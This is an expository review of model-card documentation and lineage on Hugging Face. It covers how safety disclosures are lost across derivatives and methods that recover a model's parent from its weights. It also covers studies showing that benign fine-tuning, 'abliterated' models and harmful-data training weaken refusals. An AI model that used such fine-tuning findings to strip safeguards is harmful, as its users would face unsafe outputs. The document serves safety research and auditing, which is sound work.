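The audits seem to disagree about whether popular models are better documented. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the number of downloads and the number of safety words for their 500 models. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation (R² below 0.01). But Wu and colleagues found that popular models had longer cards. They also cite an earlier study by Jones and colleagues, which rated cards from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher than the 1,000 least downloaded.

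The studies cover very different ranges of popularity. The top 500 models are fewer than one in 5,000 of those on Hugging Face, and all of them are extremely popular. A relationship that is clear across a whole population can almost disappear in such a narrow group, which statisticians call restriction of range. For instance, tall people are far more likely to become professional basketball players, but height is a much poorer guide to who plays best among professionals.

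If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it is even, the correlation within the restricted group is:

$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Here r is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the spread of popularity in the group divided by its spread in the population. Suppose the correlation across the registry is 0.3 and the top 500 models have a fifth of the registry's spread in popularity, measured on a logarithmic scale. The correlation among the top 500 would be about 0.06, and R² would be about 0.004. Chae and colleagues' result is therefore what we might see if popularity and documentation were moderately related across the registry.

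Restriction of range may be only part of the explanation. Documentation might improve as a model gains its first few thousand users, then stop improving. Counting words such as "availability" also adds noise, which would make any real relationship look weaker.

Figures for licences and datasets suggest that disclosure rises with downloads across the full range of models. About 30% of all models have a licence, compared with 73% of those with more than 100 downloads and 85% of the top 500. Publishers declared datasets for 7% of all models and 39% of those with more than 100 downloads. Different teams produced these figures using different methods, but the gaps are so large that the methods are unlikely to explain them.

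Wu and colleagues' sample falls between the two extremes. They excluded models with fewer than two likes, which reduced the number from 967,002 to 66,909. Even their "unpopular" group had therefore attracted more interest than most of the registry, and including the excluded models might well have shown a larger difference. They measured card length, not what publishers wrote about risk, and they note that this measure can't distinguish a long card from one that explains a model's limitations.

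The evidence linking a model's popularity to risk information specifically is weaker. Chakraborti and colleagues found that, among the 7,092 models, those with more likes documented risks somewhat more often, but the result depended on how they transformed the data. They found no significant relationship among the 789 leaderboard models, a smaller and more select group.

A downstream developer is therefore more likely to find a proper card on a model with thousands of users than on one with none. But within the top 500, more downloads are no reason to expect better safety information, and the publisher matters more. Chae and colleagues found many safety words on cards from Meta and Google and relatively few on cards for Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the top 500. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards and licences don't mention it.

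### A safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" for models whose weights anyone can download. It has more specific questions than an ordinary model card:

- Which models influenced this one? The publisher names the base model and any merging, but also any model that supplied training examples, answers to imitate or feedback.
- How did the publisher train the model to be safe? The publisher lists each method and says whether people or another AI system provided the feedback.
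- How does the model respond to misuse? The publisher reports its behaviour when a user makes a harmful request directly, rewords it, presents it as fiction or builds up to it over several messages.
- What did the publisher not test? There is space for known failures, untested areas and things the publisher doesn't know.
- What still applies after someone changes the model? Anyone who publishes a derivative has to update the card and repeat the safety tests after significant changes.

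The question about influence would add the most to existing cards. Hugging Face's base model field covers models that share weights, but a developer can also train a model on text generated by one whose weights it doesn't share. The new model may then pick up the other model's biases or refusal patterns. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage problem" because publishers rarely disclose such links in a standard way.

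The template's section on misuse would help the company with the story-writing app. It has entries for the behaviour observed in role-play, the number of test cases, who or what graded the answers, and the date. One example in the template, "Refuses 95% of direct requests", is far more useful than a general warning.

One objection is that the card would take a long time to complete, and publishers already blame lack of time for incomplete documentation. Chae and colleagues accept that compulsory disclosure often fails when aimed at ordinary consumers, as with privacy notices, but argue that people who read model cards have more technical knowledge and can make better use of the details. That may be true, but volunteers who publish fine-tuned models in their spare time would still have to find time to run the tests.

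Publishers might also fill in the card selectively to make their models look good. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits and checks by the registry. Their template allows some of this selective reporting, because numerical safety benchmarks are optional and many boxes require no evidence. A publisher could tick "Evaluated for demographic bias" and leave the results blank. An audit that counted ticked boxes would treat this as disclosure, just as a keyword search would count a vague warning.

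Chae and colleagues do not report a trial of the template. They suggest experiments on how downstream developers behave, which could test whether a safety card changes which model developers choose or which tests they run. Researchers could also ask publishers to complete the card for models they have already released, to see how many of the answers publishers have.

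## How records of a model's origin are lost and recovered

Audits of model cards examine each model's page separately, but a developer who picks a derivative also depends on what the publishers of the earlier models wrote. Even if an upstream developer documents a weakness carefully, someone who downloads a derivative several steps removed may never learn of it.

### Four ways to lose a fact

Suppose a language model's card warns that the model often gets drug doses for children wrong, and reports that it refuses 95% of direct requests for self-harm instructions. Users of later models can lose this information in four ways:

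- A publisher omits a fact. Someone fine-tunes the model to answer patients' questions and writes a new card that describes the added training data but leaves out the warning about doses.
- A publisher copies a statement that may no longer be true. Someone else fine-tunes the model and reuses the whole card, including the 95%, without repeating the test.
- A publisher doesn't name the parent. Another person uploads a fine-tuned version under a new name and leaves the base model field blank. The original card is still online, but users don't know that it is relevant.
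- The influence leaves no link at all. A company asks the model 50,000 medical questions and trains a different model on the answers. The new model may learn the wrong doses without sharing any weights with the first, which is the "hidden heritage problem" that Chae and colleagues describe.

If a publisher omits a warning but names the parent, a careful user can still find the warning on the parent's card. A copied score is harder to catch because nothing seems to be missing.

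### A warning passed down a chain

Suppose three people republish the model one after another, each making some changes, and each has a 0.7 probability of passing on the warning about doses. The chance that it reaches the last user is:

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.343$$

About two-thirds of users would never see the warning, even though most republishers passed it on. Naming the parent model provides some protection. If each republisher names it with probability 0.9, a user could follow the links back to the original card about 73% of the time.

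The 34% figure unrealistically assumes that republishers act independently. People who work on the same family of models often use the same software and follow the same conventions. If a shared tool either kept the warning at all three steps or dropped it at all three, the warning would get through 70% of the time. If every chain had at most one careless republisher, it would get through only 10% of the time. In all three cases 70% of republishers are careful, so we can't work out how many users receive a warning from that rate alone.

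A safety score copied from the parent model can mislead users more than a missing score. Suppose fine-tuning has reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 70%. A team that finds no score knows it has to run a test or accept the uncertainty, but a team that finds the copied score may skip the test, expect 50 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests, and get 300. The old score would still be useful if the publisher labelled it as the parent's, because the team would then know what to retest. Publishers could also record the hash of the tested file next to each score, so that anyone could see when a score belongs to a different file.

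### How documentation changes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues measured such changes in the records of 1.86 million Hugging Face models. Some family trees were nearly 40 generations deep. In a tree that deep, a warning with a 98% chance of being kept at each step would reach the last generation about 45% of the time.

Nearly all the models in family trees had a card, and most of the models without cards had no recorded relatives. This is partly because publishers name a model's parent in the card's metadata, so they have nowhere to name it if there is no card. But on average, a child's card was about half as long as its parent's, or around 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derivatives had cards with the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that training software wrote at least part of them.

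The publisher of a shorter card may link to the parent's card, so a shorter card doesn't necessarily leave the user worse off. Laufer and colleagues measured length and wording but did not check whether particular warnings were kept, so we can't tell from their data whether 0.7 is realistic.

The structured fields changed too. The licence was different in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs. If every licence had the same 15% chance of changing at each step, about 39% would change at least once in three steps. The listed task changed in 23% of pairs, so a test result copied from the parent may be for a different task. Derivatives also listed fewer languages than their parents, often only English. A missing language may mean that the model became worse at it or that the publisher didn't test it.

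The drift towards more permissive licences was fairly consistent. Laufer and colleagues could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes moved towards the end of the order, with the licences for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models near the start and more open licences near the end. Gemma's terms require anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on a copy of the agreement. Yet the Gemma licence most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain none of its restrictions on use.

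Children of the same parent also resembled one another more than they resembled the parent. If each publisher changed the metadata at random, we would expect the opposite, because each child would differ from the parent in its own way. Publishers seem to make the same changes, which is further reason to doubt the independence assumption.

These figures cover only the links that publishers declared, so they leave out the models whose users know least about their origin. There may be many such models. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their heritage.

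### From Hugging Face to GitHub

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models into finished software. They searched GitHub for Python files that named any of 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They then analysed the structure of the code to exclude files that mentioned a model only in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories that ran at least one of the models, and they used a scanning program to identify each repository's licences.

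Machine-learning licences often restrict how people may use a model, for example by banning military applications. Among the repositories studied, those that used a model with such a licence had the same type of licence only 0.4% of the time. For models with non-commercial licences, the figure was 6.7%. Most of the software had a permissive licence.

Jewitt and colleagues concluded that 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a repository broke the model's licence. This figure depends heavily on which licences are counted as compatible. The rate for the same links was 3.2% under the European Commission's rules and 1.1% under rules from an earlier study. The researchers argue that their own rules are more accurate because the European Commission's don't cover the special terms of machine-learning licences, but they acknowledge that compatibility is a matter of legal interpretation.

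I would read the 35.5% as evidence of lost information rather than as a rate of lawbreaking. Someone who reads only an application's licence will often see no sign that the model it uses comes with restrictions. But a developer who puts an MIT licence on an application is usually licensing their own code. If the application downloads the model from Hugging Face when it runs, the developer may not have distributed the model at all, and a lawyer would have to say which of the model's terms then apply.

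Many of these conflicts would be easy to fix. For 86.4% of them, the researchers' program could suggest at least one software licence that would satisfy the model's terms. Fixing the rest would require permission from the model's owner or a different model.

### An undisclosed base model

In a well-documented case, the coding tool Cursor launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without naming the base model. Cursor's post *Introducing Composer 2* credits the model's quality to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large body of data, so the phrase implies that Composer 2 had a base model, but the post doesn't say which one.

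VentureBeat reports that the outside developer spotted the Kimi identifier within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on their own computer. Moonshot AI confirmed on 20 March that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Moonshot added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, so the chain included a third firm that customers had not heard about.

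The fullest account is Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 and explains why Cursor chose it. Cursor considered how efficiently the model would run, and tested candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about coding, and how well they kept track of changing information. None of these criteria addresses bias, harmful output or problems in the training data.

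News reports differed on how much of Composer 2 came from Moonshot. According to eWeek, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind the final model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) attributes a similar figure to him, but for pretraining alone. A customer can infer little about inherited risk from either figure, because the training started from Kimi K2.5's weights, and a flaw in them could survive however much computing Cursor added.

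Cursor's launch announcement for the successor, Composer 2.5, listed "Built on Kimi K2.5" among the model's features. That one line lets customers look up Moonshot's documentation for the base model.

### Reading lineage from the weights

The developer who identified Composer 2's base model relied on a name that Cursor had left in its traffic. Without such a clue, researchers can look for evidence in the weights, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. Horwitz and colleagues developed MoTHer ("model tree heritage recovery"), a method that reconstructs a family tree of models in three steps.

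First, it measures how far apart each pair of models is. For fully fine-tuned models, it compares the weights layer by layer and takes the average distance:

$$d(u,v) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert u_l - v_l \rVert$$

Here u and v are the two models and L is the number of layers. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a 0.99 correlation with the number of fine-tuning steps between two models. Models that are very far apart probably belong to different families, so the method separates them. For LoRA adapters, it instead measures how simple the difference between two models' weights is.

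Distance can't show which of two models came first, because it is the same in both directions. The second step therefore uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

$$k(u) = \sum_{l} \frac{E[(u_l-\mu_l)^4]}{\left(E[(u_l-\mu_l)^2]\right)^2}$$

In this formula, μ is the average weight in a layer and E denotes an average over the layer's weights. The fourth power makes a few extreme weights count heavily. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis tends to rise during general pretraining and fall during fine-tuning for a specific task. If one of two models was fine-tuned from the other for a specific task, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore probably the parent. The rule reverses for general training, so the user has to know which kind of training took place.

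The last step gives each possible arrow from a parent to a child a weight equal to the distance between the two models, plus a penalty if the kurtosis suggests that the arrow points the wrong way. An algorithm then finds the minimum directed spanning tree, which is the set of arrows with the lowest total weight in which one model is the root, every other model has exactly one parent, and there are no loops.

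Suppose model A was fine-tuned into B, and B into C. The distances are 2 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 4 between A and C. A has the highest kurtosis and C the lowest, and the penalty is 1.

| Possible tree | Distance | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B → A and B → C | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| A → B and A → C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C → B → A | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Three of these trees have the same total distance, and only the penalty identifies the right one.

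MoTHer placed between 83% and 100% of the links correctly on four collections of 105 image-recognition models that Horwitz and colleagues had built. On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose lineage was already known, it made one mistake, treating version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 when they were siblings. The researchers ran only preliminary tests on merged models, which have more than one parent and so don't fit into a tree.

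The method did much worse on language models from Hugging Face. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 176 models from 16 families. Kurtosis identified the parent in 74.4% of known parent-child pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The full method found the root of only three of the 16 families. Models that researchers train for a test tend to be more uniform than models that dozens of organisations trained for different purposes, which may explain much of the difference.

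### Newer methods

Li and colleagues propose using a third relative, which they call a witness, to work out which of two models is the parent. A parent and two of its children form a triangle. The children usually learn different things, so they lie in unrelated directions from the parent, and the angle there is about 90 degrees. The angle at each child is smaller, because the path to the other child leads partly back towards the parent, and it is 45 degrees if both children have moved equally far. Of the two models, the one with the wider angle is therefore probably the parent.

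With one witness, this method picked the right parent 95.3% of the time, and with every available witness 99.4%. It fails when the two children's changes are too similar in direction, or when the child has changed much less than the witness. More precisely, it works if

$$\rho < \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

where ρ is the similarity in direction between the two children's changes (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), and λ is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. If a developer fine-tuned the child so briefly that it moved only a tenth as far as the witness, a similarity of just 0.05 would be enough to make the method fail.

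The method also assumes that the user already knows which models are related. An earlier test can help identify related models from their outputs alone. Li and colleagues found that it detected 146 of 160 true relationships and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to settle disputes about whether one model descends from another. They subtract the suspected child's weights from the suspected parent's and use the difference to build a third model, which represents what the fine-tuning changed. They then run all three models on the same inputs. If the child came from the parent, its knowledge and the third model's should add up to the parent's. A small neural network, trained on pairs of models whose relationship is known, scores how closely the combined knowledge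 matches the parent's.

The method recognised 97% of true relationships among Llama models and 99% among Qwen models, with false alarm rates of 2% and 1%. This is useful when a company suspects one particular model, but less so for a blind search, because comparing a model with 1,000 unrelated ones at a 2% false alarm rate would produce about 20 false matches. The signal also weakens with each generation. In one set of image classifiers, typical scores fell from about 0.85 for a parent to 0.55 for a grandparent and 0.42 for a great-grandparent.

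Both methods need the weights, which customers of a product like Composer 2 don't have. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which some APIs return. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the text in the training examples, and later descendants partly keep this increase. Suppose someone trained a model on maths problems and then on translation. Compared with its parent, the final model assigns higher probability only to the translation examples, but compared with its grandparent, it does so for both sets. To find a model's parent, the method looks for the candidate that differs from the model on only one task.

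This method found the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the original training examples, and 56% of the time when they had only similar ones. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in most of the trees, which had seven models each. The method did much worse than average on one set of trees, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Without the original training examples, it was right only 23% of the time on these trees, less often than if it had named the root as every model's parent.

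| Method | Question | Access needed | Accuracy on language models | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Which of two related models is the parent? | Weights of both and of a third relative | 95.3% | Children that changed little or in similar ways |
| Shang and colleagues | Does one model descend from another? | Both models' weights, the parent's starting weights, known pairs for training | 97–99% of true pairs found, 1–2% false alarms | Distant ancestors |
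| Ogawa and colleagues | Which model is each one's parent? | Text probabilities, the root, all the models and a list of the training tasks | 74% with the training examples, 56% without | Unavailable training examples, merged models |

We can't rank the methods by these percentages, because choosing between two models is much easier than finding a parent among six or more. The methods may also work less well in practice than in these tests. Li and colleagues checked their answers against the lineage that publishers had declared on Hugging Face, so they could test only documented models. They also didn't test models whose weights had been deliberately altered to hide their origin. Shang and colleagues tested one such alteration, deleting 10% of the weights before fine-tuning, and it barely affected their results, but they tried it only on image models.

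These methods are practical for most downstream developers only when they have a short list of suspected parents. Li and colleagues needed about eight hours on one specialised chip to analyse their 176 models, and searching the whole registry would mean storing and comparing millions of models. Demand may also be limited, since only about three in ten people in Ajibode and colleagues' survey had traced a model beyond its immediate parent. A successful search yields only the parent's name, so the developer still has to find the parent's card, which may not contain the warning.

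All three methods look for traces of fine-tuning, in which the child model starts from the parent's weights. None was designed to detect that a developer trained a model on another model's answers. If a company trains its own model on 50,000 answers from someone else's model, it may be the only party with a record of where those answers came from.

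## Experiments on which risks fine-tuning keeps, removes or adds

A developer who traces a fine-tuned model to its parent may find a model card with good safety results, but fine-tuning may have changed the behaviour those results measured. To find out, researchers give a model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing, so lower is better.

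A safety result can become outdated even before the upstream developer releases the model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared versions of the language model OLMo 3 from different stages of training and found that safety changed between them.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken safety training even if the new data contained nothing harmful. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model with safety training, complied with none of a set of harmful instructions. It complied with 16.1% after one pass through Alpaca and 12.1% after fine-tuning on Dolly.

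In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same thing happens with task-specific data, where each question has a right answer, as in a maths problem or a multiple-choice test. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on seven such datasets, formatted in the usual way. It still complied with none of the harmful instructions, and on a second set of harmful questions it complied less often than the original model, which had complied with 19%. GPT-3.5's compliance rate rose from 0% to 0.19% after they fine-tuned it on one of the datasets through OpenAI's API. They concluded that users with no bad intentions were unlikely to produce a harmful model.

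Zhang, Zhou and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *DataRx* (August 2026). They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights.

| | Eiras and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, all with instruction training |
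| Tasks | Maths, true-or-false questions, multiple choice, sentence completion | Maths, sentence completion, common sense, medical questions, coding, translation |
| Learning rate | Conservative, in Zhang and colleagues' view | 0.00002 and 0.0002 |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 0% on harmful instructions | 20% (Llama 3), 19% (Qwen) and 79% (Mistral) at the higher rate |

Before any fine-tuning, Mistral was much less safe than the others. On one of the three test sets, it answered 65.5% of harmful requests, compared with 12.75% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen. The fine-tuning task also affected safety. Llama 3 answered 14% of harmful requests after training on translation and 31% after training on school maths problems.

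The choice of data can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies share three datasets, including the school maths problems. But they used different models, different harmful requests and different software to grade the answers, so we can't compare 0% with 20% directly. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, where raising only the learning rate made the loss of safety substantially larger for all three models and most tasks.

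The higher rate also usually made the model better at its task, so a developer who tries several settings and keeps the most accurate model will tend to pick a less safe one without knowing it. The earlier result probably holds for a well-protected model and gentle training, but it is no longer a good reason to skip a safety test.

Developers who test only a fine-tuned model's abilities may not notice that it has become less safe. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data raised the attack success rate of Kimi-Audio, a model that accepts speech, by 53 percentage points on one set of requests, while its accuracy on reasoning questions fell by only 5 points.

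### Why refusals are easy to lose

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. Alpaca contains thousands of examples of complying with requests and few requests that call for refusal, so training on it strengthens the habit of complying. Eiras and colleagues think this is why everyday requests damaged safety more than multiple-choice questions did. Forgetting doesn't explain as easily why maths did more damage to Llama 3 than translation did.

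Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, such as "I'm sorry, but". If so, a fairly small change in how a model begins its answers could undo much of the training.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) offers another explanation, based on the weights as a whole. It places a safety-trained model in a "safe basin", a region where small changes to the weights leave its refusals intact. Fine-tuning can push the model out of the basin if the best weights for the task lie outside it. This fits the learning-rate result, since a higher rate lets the weights move further.

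Other researchers have found that refusals weaken more when the fine-tuning data resemble the data used for safety training. To check for this similarity before fine-tuning, a downstream developer would need to see the parent model's safety-training data, which upstream developers seldom release.

Several of these explanations may apply to the same model, but developers cannot yet use any of them to calculate how much a particular fine-tuning run will reduce a model's safety.

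### An audit of public derivatives

Both disputed results come from models that researchers fine-tuned themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face, often with little information about how the models were made.

They began with a January 2026 census of small language models, those with one to two billion weights. They picked the four parent models with the most fine-tuned versions and found 2,688 derivatives. They searched the derivatives' model cards for terms related to fine-tuning or safety and kept the 1,298 that matched. They then used a language model to classify these cards, and it labelled 147 (11%) as documenting safety-related aims or measures. If none of the discarded cards documented any, the share of all the derivatives would be about 5%.

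Han and Takahashi chose a varied set by hand from the better-documented cards, then narrowed it to two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The sample isn't random, so we can't use the results to estimate how often fine-tuning harms safety across the registry. It also largely excludes poorly documented derivatives, which developers have most reason to worry about.

The researchers ran every model on 15 public benchmarks. Five covered harmful requests in general, five covered help with cyberattacks, three measured refusals of harmless requests, and two measured knowledge and reasoning. Three language models judged each answer, and the majority decided. The table gives each model's change in score, in points out of 100, compared with the official instruction-trained model of its family. Negative numbers mean worse results in both columns.

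| Model | Purpose | Safety | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | |
| Parent without instruction training | General pretraining | −17.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, with safety data | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
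| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Training on harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Enforcing content rules | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software functions | +18.5 | −29.7 |

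Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama family. But this average includes the parent without instruction training, which is an earlier stage of the instruction-trained model, not a fine-tuned version of it. Without the parent, the average loss for the other seven models is about 3.1 points, and one of them improved. The results vary so much that a 95% confidence interval for this average would run from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 2.5.

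Two of those seven models may not belong in the comparison either. In the layer the researchers measured, the weights of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct differ from the instruction-trained model's by 18.3%. The parent without instruction training differs by exactly the same amount, while the other five models differ by 0.9% to 3.8%. This suggests that the two developers started from that parent, in which case their models never had the later safety training to lose. Code-instruct is 14 points safer than its probable starting point, and Aegis-SFT-DPO is 3 points safer. The other five models lost an average of only 0.9 points.

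The Qwen family's mean safety score rose by 0.7 points, but this average combines a large loss for Sushi-Coder with a large gain for Qwen3-1.7B-FC. Qwen3-1.7B-FC also became far more likely to refuse harmless requests, so a customer-service company might be unable to use it despite its improved safety.

Some publishers made their models unsafe on purpose. The publisher of Abliterated set out to remove refusals, and the publisher of hh_harmful trained it on harmful examples. Both models' safety scores fell by less than three points, perhaps because small models are not very safe to begin with. Even the instruction-trained Llama scored only 55.8 out of 100, meaning the judges found an average of 44% of its answers unsafe. Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average safety score rose by 1.4 points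 in the first group and fell by 2.3 in the second, but half the models in each group had unsafe training or weakened refusals by design, so these averages are of little use for judging how fine-tuning changes safety unintentionally.

Small differences in the table may also be noise. The three judges agreed unanimously on only 22% of the answers they graded, and Han and Takahashi treat the exact sizes as rough. The larger changes are less likely to be noise, and they don't follow from what the publishers wrote. The card for Aegis-SFT-DPO documents content-safety training, yet that model had the largest loss of any fine-tuned model in the audit. Vikhr-Instruct improved, although its card doesn't mention safety.

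### Does medical training make a model safer?

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested whether training a model on medical material also teaches it some medical ethics, as a hospital might hope. The study compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts.

Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. Another language model judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles. The medical models violated them less often, by an average of 3.4 percentage points, but only seven of the 14 were safer than their counterparts. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

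Whether safety rose or fell depended on who had done the fine-tuning. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the Llama models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe in its 4-billion-parameter version but safer in its 27-billion-parameter version. With only 14 pairs, the test could have missed a modest average benefit. But a hospital choosing one model can't rely on an average, because half the medical models were no safer than the general ones.

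Knowing the parent model would give a developer a rough idea of how safe a derivative might be. All 17 models from the Llama family in the robot test broke the principles more than 60% of the time, and Mistral remained the least safe of Zhang and colleagues' three models whatever they trained it on. The developer also needs to know exactly which parent it was, because someone who assumed that code-instruct came from the instruction-trained Llama would probably conclude that fine-tuning had removed safety training that the parent never had.

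Derivatives in the same Qwen family ranged from 13 points less safe to 18 points safer, so a developer could not tell from the parent's name how much fine-tuning had changed the model, or in which direction. Han and Takahashi also measured how far each model's internal refusal signal had shifted from that of the instruction-trained model. Across 20 models, the size of this shift was only weakly related to the overall loss of performance.

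A model's parent also matters when developers try to make it safer. From each instruction-trained model, Han and Takahashi built a small add-on that developers can attach to that model's derivatives without retraining them. Developers can use the add-on only if they know which family their model belongs to. It raised the Llama family's average safety score by 8.5 points but lowered the overall score of three of the eight models.

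### Screening the fine-tuning data

Developers who fine-tune models themselves can also try to prevent the loss by checking their data. An ordinary content filter helps little, because harmless examples contain nothing for it to flag. OpenAI's filter flagged at most 0.14% of the examples in the task datasets that Eiras and colleagues used, when the examples were in their usual format.

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, instead look at how language models represent each example internally. They first run pairs of safe and unsafe answers through three safety-trained models and identify the patterns of activity typical of each kind. They then give every fine-tuning example z a risk score:

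$$r(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\phi^{(k)}_{\text{unsafe}}(z) - \phi^{(k)}_{\text{safe}}(z)\right)$$

K is the number of models, here three. Each φ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the example matches the unsafe or safe patterns in one model. If an example scores 0.6 for unsafe and 0.4 for safe in all three models, its risk score is 0.2. The developer removes the examples with the highest risk scores before fine-tuning. A finer version scores parts of an answer, so that training can skip a risky passage and still use the rest.

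The researchers tested this on four models not used in the scoring. The table gives attack success rates after training on Alpaca.

| Model | All data | Random examples removed | Riskiest examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 62.0% | 59.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.1% | 29.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.1% | 41.8% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 22.1% | 8.8% |

Performance on ordinary requests fell by half a point or less. Removing random examples barely helped, so the benefit came from which examples were removed, not from training on less data. The screened models still answered 9% to 17% of harmful requests. Alpaca and Dolly are also general collections, and the method may do less for a set of maths problems, where risky examples could be harder to tell apart from the rest.

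Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data is an alternative, but it can make the model more vulnerable to attack. Zhang and colleagues added one example from a public safety dataset for every 100 task examples. When they chose random examples from the Aegis dataset, the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 fell from 20.2% to 7.5%. With random examples from BeaverTails, it rose to 59.2%, probably because some of that dataset's examples are of poor quality.

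The study's own method, DataRx, chooses examples that teach the model something it lacks. It compares the dataset's reference refusal with the model's own answer to the same request and prefers requests where the two are far apart, because an example adds little if the model already refuses. DataRx reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 answered to 13.7% with BeaverTails and 4.3% with Aegis. Mistral still answered 62% and 30%, so good examples could not fully make up for a weak starting point. Safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

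Screening requires access to the training data. A developer who downloads a model that is already fine-tuned would need its publisher to release that data, but only 362 of the 1,298 model cards in Han and Takahashi's census even documented the training dataset.

### Does bias from pretraining survive?

Researchers studied whether biases survive fine-tuning before they studied whether refusals do, and their results on bias conflict. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier work. Most of it used older language models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, and found little relationship between a model's bias before fine-tuning and its bias afterwards. One 2021 study did find a relationship, and found that reducing bias in the original model made the models fine-tuned from it fairer.

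Part of the conflict may come from the measurements, because many researchers used one test before fine-tuning and a different one afterwards. If a model associates "nurse" with women in the first test and treats men and women equally in the second, fine-tuning may have removed the bias, or the second test may not detect it.

Sivakumar and colleagues avoided this by using the same measure throughout. They gave models sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They mainly tested whether bias persists when a developer adapts a model by writing prompts. It did, with correlations of at least 0.94 across 40 occupations. They also compared models before and after instruction training, and for Mistral and Falcon the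 correlation was above 0.98.

A high correlation means that the pattern of bias stays the same, but the bias can still shrink. If instruction training halved a model's bias for every occupation, the correlation would be 1. Sivakumar and colleagues found that instruction training partly reduced the bias. They don't claim that the parent's bias causes the later bias, since both could come from stereotypes common in all kinds of text.

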